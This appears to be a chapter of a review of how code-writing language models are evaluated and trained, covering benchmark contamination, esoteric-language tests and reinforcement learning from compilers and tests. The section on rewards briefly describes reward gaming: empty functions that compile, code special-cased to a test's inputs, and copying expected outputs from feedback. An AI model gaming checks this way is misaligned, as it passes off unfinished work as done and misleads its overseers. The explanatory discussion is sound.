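When a model gives a right answer after flawed reasoning, it may have made a lucky guess, worked out the answer internally while its written reasoning went wrong, or recognised the answer. In each case, the written reasoning did not lead to the answer in the way a reader would assume. The prompt in this study asked each model to complete the assertion and explain its reasoning, so a model could give the answer first, and an explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

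Larger models might do better, but even a sound explanation doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. As with hidden states, researchers can test for that dependence by changing an intermediate value. Suppose a model has written that `total` is 7 halfway through a loop. A researcher could change the 7 to an 8 and let the model continue. If the rest of the loop only adds to `total`, an answer that depends on the written steps should go up by one. An answer that the model had already reached in another way should stay the same. The model might also notice the error and correct it, which would show that it was comparing the text with the program.

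The result could well depend on how long the computation is. If the conjectures behind the theorem are correct, a model that is reliably right about a program with thousands of swaps must be using, in some form, the steps it wrote, but it may not need them for a ten-line function.

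## Writing programs for problems and languages the model has not seen

A model that writes a correct program may have worked out the solution or seen it during training. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and programming sites host many users' answers to the same exercises. Researchers use the term contamination for cases where a model's training data include an evaluation's problems or answers.

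Developers can search their training data for test problems and delete the matches, but the search can miss reworded problems. Outside researchers usually can't search the data, so they look for signs of contamination in how a model behaves, or they set tasks whose solutions nobody is likely to have published.

### Problems newer than the training data

A model can't have copied the solution to a problem written after its developers collected the training data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) used this fact to build *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark that they could keep extending. They collected 511 problems from contests held on three programming sites between May 2023 and May 2024 and recorded each problem's date. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and a program had to pass all of the problem's tests, about 17 on average, to count as correct.

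The researchers then compared each model's scores on problems published before and after its cutoff, the date at which its training data end. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved roughly 60% of the May 2023 problems on the site LeetCode and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released it. GPT-4o's score on LeetCode problems also dropped starting in November 2023, its official cutoff. Mistral's Codestral model scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

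The later problems might simply have been harder. To allow for this, one can subtract the drop of a second model that had no cutoff between the two periods:

excess drop = (A before − A after) − (B before − B after)

Suppose the suspect model A's score falls from 50% to 30% while model B's falls from 45% to 38%. Harder problems could account for seven points of A's drop, leaving 13 to be explained. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which may be false if one model is much weaker.

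Jain and colleagues did not calculate this figure, but they made the comparisons it is based on. GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended in April 2023, before any of the problems appeared, and its scores did not change drastically from month to month. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's scores also stayed fairly steady on problems from another site, AtCoder. Each result could be explained by older LeetCode problems in the training data, but not by a general rise in difficulty.

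Scores for single months are noisy. The set has 235 LeetCode problems, or about 18 a month, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points. DeepSeek's fall from 60% to almost zero is far too large to be noise. Codestral's eight-point drop is weaker evidence, because a slightly harder batch of problems could have caused it.

Jain and colleagues found another warning sign when they compared models' scores on two tests. A small instruction-tuned DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on an extended version of HumanEval but only 26.3% on the easy problems in LiveCodeBench. Several other fine-tuned open models showed a similar gap, while base models mostly did about equally well on both. The fine-tuning data may have included HumanEval's problems, but many exercises in the same style could have had much the same effect by teaching the models to write that kind of short function.

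### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Large software projects offer a more direct test of memory. SWE-bench contains real bug reports, called issues, from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code changes that resolved them. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 issues checked by human reviewers, became a standard test for coding agents. An agent normally receives an issue and the whole project, and has to find and fix the fault.

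Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models only a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed changing. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the path of a file in the real fix. They repeated the test on other sets of issues, and separately scored the issues that contained no file paths or import statements. The table gives the results, in percent, for o3, which did best on SWE-bench Verified.

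| Source of the issues | All issues | Issues without path clues |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76 | 70 |
| Rest of SWE-bench, same 12 projects | 69 | 63 |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59 | 50 |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55 | 47 |
| Eleven C# projects | 30 | 18 |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its text gives a top score of 68% for the newer issues and less than 53% for the seven other projects, so the size of those two drops is uncertain.

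Liang and colleagues interpret these results as signs of both memory of individual issues and familiarity with the 12 projects. Familiarity with the projects seems very likely. One issue concerns `RidgeClassifierCV`, a component of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, and someone who knows the library well could probably name the right file without having read the issue before. This familiarity also helps with real work on scikit-learn, but it doesn't carry over to a company's private code.

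The evidence that the model remembers individual issues is less clear. Human reviewers chose the Verified issues partly because they were well described, which could make the file easier to guess. Projects also rename and add files over time, so newer issues may refer to a layout the model never learned. The seven other projects include PyTorch and pandas, which are very large, and the paper's comparison of project sizes leaves them out.

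The results of another experiment are harder to explain by general familiarity. The researchers deleted the functions that the official fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in each answer also appeared in the official version. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 28.7% on other SWE-bench issues and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. Any two correct versions of a function will overlap somewhat, but this doesn't explain why the overlap was nearly twice as high on the older, more widely copied Verified issues as on the newer ones.

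The models also completed files from the lines just before a change. They exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in between 11.7% and 31.6% of SWE-bench Verified issues. A one-line change may be easy to guess from the lines above it, so it is hard to tell how much of this was memory without running the same test on newer issues.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) uses a procedure that separates guessing from recall more carefully. People first show a model an issue's identifier and a small part of its description, then reveal the rest piece by piece. After each piece, they check whether the model has produced issue-specific details that the prompt has not yet mentioned. If the model names the right function before the prompt describes the fault, it must have got the name from somewhere other than the prompt.

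A model that remembers a file's location still has to write the repair, and a coding agent can find the file by searching the project. The 17-point difference for o3 between Verified and newer issues therefore can't be subtracted from its score as a coding agent.

### Small changes to a familiar language

Changing the language can also make a copied solution fail, even if the model has seen the problem before. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) asked models to write programs in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. The prompt explained this change and added that `range`, which produces a sequence of numbers, starts from 1 by default and keeps the same upper limit.

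Here is a standard way to add up a list in Python:

```
total = 0
for i in range(len(nums)):
    total += nums[i]
```

For `[4, 9, 2]`, Python adds the numbers at positions 0, 1 and 2 and gets 15. In ThonPy, `range(3)` produces only 1 and 2, so the loop adds 4 and 9 and stops at 13. To include the last number, the programmer has to write `range(len(nums) + 1)`. The version with `range(len(nums))` looks normal and runs without an error, so a model that reproduces the Python pattern gets no warning.

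The study found that GPT-4 and other models of the time could still do some of the work under changed rules, but did substantially worse than under the usual ones. This held across its tasks, which also included arithmetic and chess. Interference from habit is a likely cause, as it was when Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the meanings of operators. But the average drop also depends on how many problems the change affects. For example, a loop that begins `for n in nums` doesn't use positions, so it works in both languages.

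ThonPy is still almost entirely Python. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested languages that differ more, and found that models could write some correct code from documentation and a few examples, though far less than in common languages. Examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% on Pyth, a terse language related to Python. Examples may help most when a model can translate them into something it already knows.

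### Languages with very little code to copy

People design esoteric programming languages as jokes or puzzles, with little intention that anyone use them for real work. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems and asked models to solve them in five such languages. GitHub topic labels, which miss many projects, identify 684,596 projects for Python but only 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays.

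Brainfuck has eight commands and a row of memory cells. The commands `>` and `<` move between cells, `+` and `-` change the current cell by one, and square brackets repeat what is inside them until the current cell is zero. This program adds one cell to the next:

```
[->+<]
```

If the cells hold 3 and 4, the loop subtracts 1 from the first and adds 1 to the second three times, leaving 0 and 7. Nothing has a name, so in a longer program the writer has to remember what each cell holds and which one is current. Of the other languages, Befunge-98 puts its instructions on a grid and can run them in any direction, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Unlambda builds everything out of functions.

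The problems ranged from adding two numbers to standard algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, so they could already produce the required algorithms. With full documentation in the prompt and a single answer per problem, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any esoteric language. With three solved examples added to the prompt, no model solved more than 8.8%. The highest score with any prompting method was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 on Befunge-98. No model solved any problem in the esoteric languages above the easiest of the four difficulty levels.

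In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote legal programs, but many of them gave the wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of its programs failed before they started running. Having the rules in the prompt was evidently not enough for the model to follow them while writing a whole program.

Sharma and Chopra treat these scores as a measure of how well models generalise beyond their training data. But the languages are also hard by design, and a person who has just read the Brainfuck manual would struggle to sort a list in it. Scarce training data and awkward commands both lower the scores, and a comparison with Python scores doesn't show how much each contributes.

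Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested coding agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. An agent could run its programs any number of times and keep files from one problem to the next. It had three submissions per problem and was told only how many of six hidden tests each passed. The prompt contained no solved examples. The table compares GPT-5.4's results with the earlier ones, in percent.

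| What GPT-5.4 had | Brainfuck | Befunge-98 | Whitespace | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, one answer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Documentation and three solved examples | 2.5 | 8.8 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds with the interpreter | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| A workspace, unlimited runs and three submissions | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The rise from 0% to 100% in Whitespace means that the zero was not a permanent limit on what the model could do. Both studies limited a single response to 32,000 tokens, but the agent could write many responses for each problem, so it also had far more computation available. More attempts without feedback would not have produced the same gain, since eight independent samples raised GPT-5.4's score on Befunge-98 only from 5.0% to 8.8%.

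### How the agents did it

The two strongest agents, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, often avoided writing Brainfuck at all. They wrote Python programs that produced Brainfuck, which the researchers call metaprogramming. A simplified piece of such a generator might look like this:

```
def add_into(source, target):
    gap = target - source
    return "[-" + ">" * gap + "+" + "<" * gap + "]"
```

Calling `add_into(0, 1)` returns the program above, and `add_into(0, 3)` returns a version that reaches the cell three places along. Python now counts the cells, and the agent can name them. On one problem, Opus submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck and failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed all six tests.

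When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Allowing generators in JavaScript instead of Python made little difference. Even without a generator, GPT-5.4 solved about 36% of the problems, compared with 2.5% when it had only documentation and one answer. The interpreter and extra computation therefore helped a good deal on their own, although the two studies differed in too many ways to determine exactly how much each factor contributed.

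Trial and error can't fully explain the results, because weaker agents had the same unlimited access to the interpreter. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 5% of the Brainfuck problems, and changing the number of runs hardly affected its results, whereas Opus improved with more runs. This fits Kambhampati's view that a checker can only select from what the model proposes, but it doesn't explain why some models' proposals improve so much after an error message.

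Sharma and colleagues also tested what the weaker agents lacked. They first described the strategy to three of them, then gave them working Python functions for building programs, but no solutions to the problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems both before and after the description, and 64 with the functions. GPT-5.4 mini solved 5 at first, 8 with the description and 53 with the functions. Haiku never solved more than 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use functions that they had trouble writing themselves, while Haiku could not combine the functions even when it had them.

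These results fit parts of all three accounts of how models succeed. The agents relied on an interpreter and on Python, a language full of familiar patterns, as the regularity account predicts. But to write a correct generator, they had to understand accurately what each Brainfuck command does, which favours the meaning account. They also kept track of many cells most reliably when Python did it for them, as one would expect if models rely on a collection of procedures that work much better in some places than in others.

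*The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* found a similar indirect approach in ordinary languages. It compared recent models on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and they sometimes worked out a solution in Python before writing it in a less familiar target language. In an earlier test on the esoteric problems, agents scored much lower. EsoLang-Bench's project page reports a best score of 13.8%, by OpenAI's Codex agent on Brainfuck, so having an interpreter doesn't guarantee the later, higher scores.

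### Rare languages with practical uses

A language treated as unseen may only be scarce in the training data. FORM is a language for manipulating very large formulas, used mainly in particle physics. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), no model wrote a single legal FORM program on a set of 100 tasks unless it had the documentation. On another set, of tasks closer to general symbolic programming, three large models solved between 7 and 9 of 22 problems without documentation, and a strict check confirmed the answers. The study classes FORM as a language with essentially no training data, but a model can't guess the syntax of a language it has never seen. Those three models must have learned some FORM, and the models failed every task in the first set without documentation because they hadn't learned particular idioms.

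Companies with private languages have to decide how best to give a model the knowledge it lacks. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares several methods, including putting examples in the prompt, retrieving relevant paragraphs of the manual, and training the model further on the language. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let an agent consult the documentation and run code while it worked. On Cangjie, a language Huawei introduced in 2024, this did better than methods that only retrieve passages for the prompt. As with Brainfuck, being able to run code seems to help more than reading about the language.

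### Contests with freshly written problems

Esoteric languages make easy problems hard to express. In programming contests, contestants use ordinary languages to solve hard problems that the organisers have kept secret. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours.

At the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, a system from OpenAI solved all 12 problems, one more than the best student team. By OpenAI's account, the system solved 11 problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote candidate programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. The number of submissions therefore doesn't include the candidates the system discarded or measure how much computation it used.

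Three months earlier, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) had reported much lower scores. The best model it tested solved 53% of medium problems and none of the hard ones, with one attempt and no tools. Some of the difference from the ICPC result must come from how the systems worked, since nine submissions can succeed where a single attempt would usually fail. But repeated submissions alone can't explain the 11 problems that the ICPC system solved on its first submission. The system must have written correct programs and identified them before submitting them.

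Results on past contests are less informative than results on the 2025 finals, whose exact problems the models could not have seen before. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compares models with the medal thresholds of earlier contests and reports gold-level performance at the ICPC finals and a silver for Gemini 2.5 Pro at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Solutions to old contest problems are easy to find online, so these scores could include some recall.

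### What makes a problem new

Contest problems are new in that nobody has published their solutions, but most of them combine known techniques. Suppose three machines take 2, 3 and 7 minutes to make an item, and we need to find when they will have made at least ten items in total. After t minutes they have made ⌊t/2⌋ + ⌊t/3⌋ + ⌊t/7⌋ items, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This is 9 at minute 11 and 11 at minute 12, so the answer is 12. For large numbers, a programmer would use binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible times. A model could solve this problem without having seen it by combining two familiar techniques, the counting formula and binary search.

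Now suppose each item spoils after five minutes, and the task is to find when there will first be six fresh items. The number of fresh items rises and falls, reaching six at minute 10 and dropping to four at minute 11. A binary search that checks minute 11 finds too few items, moves on to later times, and misses the answer. The wording of the problem has barely changed, but the familiar technique no longer works because it depends on the count never falling.

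The two problems are equally new by publication date. The first can be solved by combining known pieces, while the second also requires noticing when one of those pieces stops being valid. This is close to the distinction between combining rules of thumb and tracking what a program does. Publication dates can't be used to make that distinction, and contest scores can be used only if someone examines which problems require tracking what the program does.

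Human programmers also depend on known patterns. ICPC contestants practise on old problems and may bring a printed notebook of standard algorithms, and Hindle and colleagues found that working programmers constantly repeat themselves. A good programmer who had to write a long Brainfuck program would probably build a generator too. Reusing a technique is therefore not evidence against reasoning in a model. Pairs of problems like the two about the machines would be better evidence, particularly if researchers also gave them to people and checked whether people and models made the same mistake on the second.

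## How compilers and tests become a training signal

Access to an interpreter helped GPT-5.4 solve the Brainfuck problems without changing the model's weights. Developers also run code during training and use the results to update the weights. How much a model can learn this way depends on the feedback it receives, which may be a pass-or-fail result, an error message, or the value of every variable at every line.

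Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, sort research by the decision a test affects. A test can determine which program to submit, how to revise it, what goes into the training data, or only what score to report, so two systems that both "use tests" may have little in common.

### Filtering, and training on what passes

The simplest use of tests comes after training. Contest problems usually include a few worked examples, so software can draw many programs from a model, run them on the examples and discard the ones that fail. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists results for this method on APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems. Codex solved 0.92% of the problems with one sample per problem, and 6.75% when it drew a thousand and submitted one that had passed the examples. At least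 one of the thousand was correct for 7.87% of the problems, so the examples were usually enough to find a correct program when the samples included one.

Filtering doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is no better at the next problem, which takes another thousand samples. More samples also bring diminishing returns. A small version of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, solved 7.17% of the problems with five submissions chosen from a thousand samples, and 11.42% with five chosen from fifty thousand.

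To make the gain last, a developer can add the passing programs to the training data. The learning rule is ordinary next-token prediction, restricted to those programs:

loss = −Σ log p(program | problem), summed over the programs that passed

The model is trained on programs that it wrote itself. The tests only determine which programs are kept, and the failed programs are not used in training.

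In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on its own correct programs. They sampled 100 conversations for each training problem, giving the model up to three attempts per conversation, and kept the final programs from the 313,639 conversations that ended in a correct one. After training on these programs, the model's score rose from 25.9% to 27.7% on one set of new problems and fell from 27.5% to 27.2% on another. One likely reason for the small effect is that most of the passing programs come from easy problems, so the model mainly practises what it already does well.

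### Learning from failures too

Reinforcement learning from tests also uses the programs that fail. The model writes a program, software runs the tests and turns the result into a number r, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights:

change in weights ∝ (r − b) × ∇ log p(program | problem)

The last term is the direction that moves the weights toward making this program more probable. The baseline b is the expected result. The weights move in that direction if r is above b, and in the opposite direction if r is below b. Training only on passing programs amounts to setting b to 0 and r to 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so failures have no effect.

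*Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) recounts that researchers in 2022 first rewarded code that compiled, and that CodeRL then rewarded code that passed unit tests. CodeRL's reward had four levels. Le and colleagues subtracted a baseline from this reward, which was the reward for the program the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. The last two columns of the table show the reward minus the baseline (r − b) for two possible baselines.

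| Result of the sampled program | r | If the baseline program failed a test | If the baseline program did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Crashes when run | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Fails a test | −0.3 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 | +1.3 | +2.0 |

The last column implies that if the model's usual answer doesn't compile, training raises the probability of a program that compiles but gives wrong answers. Le and colleagues intended this, because it lets a weak model learn from imperfect programs. Of the variants they compared, the one without the baseline lost the most accuracy.

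A single score for a whole program also doesn't identify which part caused a failure, even though one stray space can break a Python program that is otherwise correct. Le and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the test result, and used its estimates to give some tokens more weight than others. *RLTF* (2023) used the error to decide which code to penalize. It penalized the faulty line for an out-of-bounds index, but the whole program for running out of time.

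### Eight attempts at the same problem

Many recent systems get the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The best-known method, which DeepSeek used to train R1, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, write its central quantity, the advantage, as

advantage of program i = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

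The advantage replaces r − b in the learning rule. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one problem and two of them pass every test. Those two get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, or about 0.43. Each passing program therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing program has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. The upward and downward pushes balance, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

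Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ockhamareto* that GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in a sample. If a failing program contains a correct sorting routine, training makes the routine less probable along with the bug. But the routine probably also appears in passing programs, where training makes it more probable. Over many groups, much of this cancels out, and the remaining effect reflects the differences between passing and failing attempts. When a reasoning model writes out steps before its program, those steps are part of the sample too, so training on tests can favour one way of working through a problem over another, even though the tests check only the final code.

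Now suppose all eight programs fail. Every reward is 0 and so is the mean, so every advantage is 0. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group provides no training signal, even if one program was a single character away from correct. A group in which all eight programs pass provides no signal either.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both passes and failures is

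1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

This is about 90% when p is 0.25 but only 8% when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns mostly from problems it already solves some of the time, which matters for whether such training can add abilities or only select among existing ones.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each problem counts. If one program in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, compared with 1 for each passing program if four pass. Without the division, the figures would be 0.875 and 0.5, much closer together. Wang and colleagues leave the division out for this reason.

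Training with pass-or-fail rewards updates the weights using at most one result per program, however long the program is, and the only correct answers it uses are ones the model wrote itself. Next-token prediction provides far more information because the training text contains a right answer for every token.

### What compiling teaches and what tests teach

*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses two rewards, depending on what is available. If a problem has unit tests, the reward has the same four levels as CodeRL's. Otherwise, code that compiles earns +1 and code that doesn't earns −1. Consider what the simpler reward would do with this Java function:

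```
static void sort(int[] nums) { }
```

If the reward is +1 for any code that compiles, a sorting function with an empty body that compiles gets the same reward as one that works. Training on this reward can teach a model to close its brackets, declare its names and match its types, but the reward doesn't favour sorting the list over leaving it unchanged. If anything, the empty body is safer because it contains less code that could fail to compile.

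A test that sorts `[3, 1, 2]` would catch the empty function. But tests check code only on the inputs they contain, so code with a special case for that list would also earn the reward. Models sometimes learn to earn rewards in ways like this.

A compile-only reward also becomes less useful once most of a model's programs compile. Gemma-2-2B, the small model that Biagiola and colleagues tested, wrote TypeScript that compiled 91.8% of the time, though most of its programs were wrong. If that compile rate held for every problem, all the programs would compile in about half of the groups of eight, and those groups would provide no training signal. On the same assumption, this would happen in about 86% of groups for Qwen-2.5-32B, which compiled 98.1% of the time.

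### Credit for getting part of the way

One way to learn from groups in which every program fails is to rank the failures. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, used the following rewards to train Qwen3-32B to write fast programs:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No program in the answer | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
| Crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives wrong output | 0.10 |
| Correct | At least 0.15, and more if it is fast |

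The share of unseen tasks that the model solved correctly rose from 11.1% to 54.6%. Every correct program gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but under GRPO a program's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. Suppose that four of eight programs don't compile, two crash and two give wrong output. The mean reward is 0.0375 and the standard deviation about 0.041, so under the standard formula the two with wrong output each have an advantage of about +1.5. This is nearly as large as the advantage of the correct programs in the earlier example, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale between a reward of 0.10 and a reward of 1.

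This credit fades once the model starts to succeed. If one of the two wrong programs had been correct and fast, with a reward of 1, the mean would be 0.15. The remaining wrong program would then be below the mean, so training would make it less probable.

A second form of partial credit rewards a program for the share of tests it passes. Wang and colleagues found that this left fewer groups without a signal, but the trained model did worse on contest problems than one trained with a pass-or-fail reward. They attribute the result to the large number of easy tests. For 53% of the problems in their training set, Qwen3-8B already passed more than nine in ten of the tests over 80% of the time.

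For example, suppose a problem has 18 easy tests and two hard ones. Program A uses a naive method that passes all the easy tests but neither hard one, so it scores 18/20, or 0.90. Program B uses the right method, but a small slip makes it fail five easy tests, so it scores 15/20, or 0.75. Training therefore favours A, even though B may be much closer to a full solution.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to give each test its own weight:

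weight of a test = e^(−αρ) / (N + δ)

Here ρ is the share of the model's programs that pass the test, and N estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate. The constant α controls how much extra weight hard tests get, and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by N makes the 18 easy tests together count about as much as the two hard ones. A then gets full marks for the easy group and nothing for the hard group, a total of 1. B gets 13/18 for the easy group and full marks for the hard group, a total of 1.72. These totals leave out the factor with α, which would increase B's lead. Wang and colleagues combine this score with a reward for passing the whole suite, and report gains of up to 8.83 points in pass@1.

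However, a test may have a low pass rate because the test itself is wrong, and the formula would then give it extra weight.

### Learning to use an error message

A model can also read test results as text and then try again. Le and colleagues trained a separate model to do this on pairs of failed and correct programs, along with the type of error. Gehring and colleagues instead trained one model to both write and revise programs.

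The model had up to three attempts at each contest problem. After each attempt, software ran a small set of public tests, and if any failed, it added a message to the conversation with the input, the expected output and what the program had returned. The model got a reward of +1 if its last program passed all the public tests and a larger set of private tests, and −1 otherwise, with a small penalty for any answer that contained no valid code. Because the messages revealed expected outputs, a model rewarded only on the public tests could have copied those outputs into its next program.

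The learning rule is again a policy gradient, with a separate network that predicts the expected reward at each point in the conversation as the baseline. The reward also includes a penalty that grows as the model diverges from its starting version. The error message affects what the model writes next, but training does not teach the model to reproduce it. Training favours revisions that lead to a correct program, so it also favours using the error message if that helps.

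One task was to find the largest remainder when dividing one number by another, with both numbers between l and r. The trained model's first program printed 13 for the range from 8 to 26, where the right answer was 12. After receiving this feedback, the model wrote a program that tried every divisor in the range. That method is correct, but the ranges went up to a billion, and the next feedback message reported a timeout. The third program calculated the best divisor directly and passed every test.

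Gehring and colleagues compared three attempts that used feedback with three separate attempts at the same problem. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Llama 3.1 model | Separate attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B after training | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B before training | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| 70B after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

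Before training, the messages hardly helped, and the models often repeated the same program after being told it was wrong. After training, both models benefited from feedback. The smaller model got slightly worse at separate attempts, so its entire gain came from revising.

The improvement might have come from trying a greater variety of programs, regardless of what was in the messages. To check, the researchers replaced the real messages given to the trained models with ones produced by a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models then succeeded at repairs much less often, and a conversation was less likely to end in a correct program. The chance that at least one of ten conversations would do so fell only slightly. The models were evidently using the messages, but trying varied programs helped too. Even with the wrong messages, a conversation stopped as soon as a program passed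 the real public tests, which still gave the models some help in choosing which program to submit.

That experiment changed the feedback only after training. In another, the researchers withheld feedback during training and asked the 8B model for three programs with no messages in between, though the reward still depended on the tests. This training raised the share of test problems solved from 10.5% to 10.9%, while training with feedback raised it to 16.0%. This suggests that practice with the messages mattered a lot. The comparison is slightly unfair, however, because the model without feedback always had to write a third program and could replace a correct one with a wrong one.

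Gehring and colleagues also found that the trained models gave fewer wrong outputs on their first attempt, though they exceeded the time limit more often, and made larger edits between attempts. Some of the skill carried over to easier problems with differently worded feedback messages. On an extended version of HumanEval, the 70B model's score with feedback rose from 75.0% to 80.4%.

In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what programs output, and then used reinforcement learning to train it to repair programs. A repair received no reward if it broke any test that the old program had passed. This discourages the model from fixing one case by breaking another, which a reward based on the number of tests passed might allow. The finished system solved an average of 34.66% of the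 problems in four collections, compared with about 25% for a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family without this training. The system also used several rounds of testing and repair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on output prediction.

### Training on execution traces

A team at Meta gave its model much more information about each run. *CWM* (2025) describes the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on execution traces. The following function does the same calculation as one of the paper's examples:

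```
def grow(start, steps):
    total = start
    for i in range(steps):
        total = total + total * i
    return total
```

A test of `grow(1, 3)` checks only that the result is 6. A trace also records that `total` starts at 1, stays at 1 when `i` is 0, becomes 2 when `i` is 1, and becomes 6 when `i` is 2. The team wrote each trace as text, alternating between the local variables and the line about to run, and trained the model to predict it. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but many of the tokens are now values that a real interpreter computed. If the model predicts that `total` becomes 3 when `i` is 1, training corrects that step directly. With a reward from tests, the model would learn only that the whole program had failed.

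The team traced more than 120 million Python functions, along with contest solutions and the tests of real software projects. Another model rewrote many of the traces in ordinary English, and the team discarded the descriptions that ended in a wrong result. A description with a mistake in the middle could still have passed this check.

The training data also included 3 million records of agents trying to fix bugs by editing files and running commands. The team kept the failed attempts because it wanted the model to learn how a computer responds to an agent's actions, which an unsuccessful edit teaches just as well as a successful one. Data like these and the traces made up 30% of a 5-trillion-token training stage. Afterwards, the team used reinforcement learning on contest problems, mathematics and software projects.

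The finished model got 94.3% on CRUXEval's output prediction task and 68.6% on LiveCodeBench. These scores reflect all of its training, so they don't show how much the traces contributed. CRUXEval is also public, and GPT-5.2 scored 99% on it until Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs or the prompt, so a score on altered questions would be more informative. The team presents its own evidence that traces improve code writing as early results. If traces do help, a natural explanation is the meaning account, in which keeping track of a program's state is useful for writing code.

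### Checking, writing tests and longer reasoning

In one of CWM's examples, the model wrote a solution to a contest problem, made up test cases, predicted their outputs, and ran the program to check its predictions. The team did not train it directly for this sequence, but the training data included many examples of agents running tests that it could imitate. A single example can't show how often the model checks its work or whether the checks catch mistakes.

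The evidence is better for writing tests, because researchers have rewarded that skill directly. In *EXECCRITIC*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained one agent to write a test from a bug report and another to repair the code. They rewarded tests that failed on the faulty project and passed after the official fix, and gave a higher reward if the tests also distinguished correct repairs from incorrect ones. After training, the agent wrote a test that failed before the fix and passed after it for 62.2% of bugs, up from 22.2%. Reinforcement learning doesn't explain the whole gain, since the agent first learned from examples written by a stronger model.

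Better tests also led to better repairs on SWE-bench Verified. An untrained repair agent fixed 61.2% of the issues without any generated tests. Tests from the untrained test writer lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from GPT-5.6 Sol raised it to 65.3%. Bad tests can apparently lead an agent to abandon a good repair or accept a poor one. After training, the repair agent fixed 68.3% on its own and 72.6% with tests from the trained writer. Writing the tests and revising the repairs took extra computation, which may account for some of this 4.3-point gain.

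Huang and colleagues measured how well models write tests by planting small bugs in working functions and counting how many the tests caught. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for catching bugs with few tests, and gave each test credit for the bugs it was the first to find. The trained model caught 49.9% of the planted bugs with an average of 2.6 tests per function. A 27-billion-parameter model without this training caught 30.5%. Giving each test its own credit probably helped, because a single reward for the whole set can't distinguish useful tests from redundant ones.

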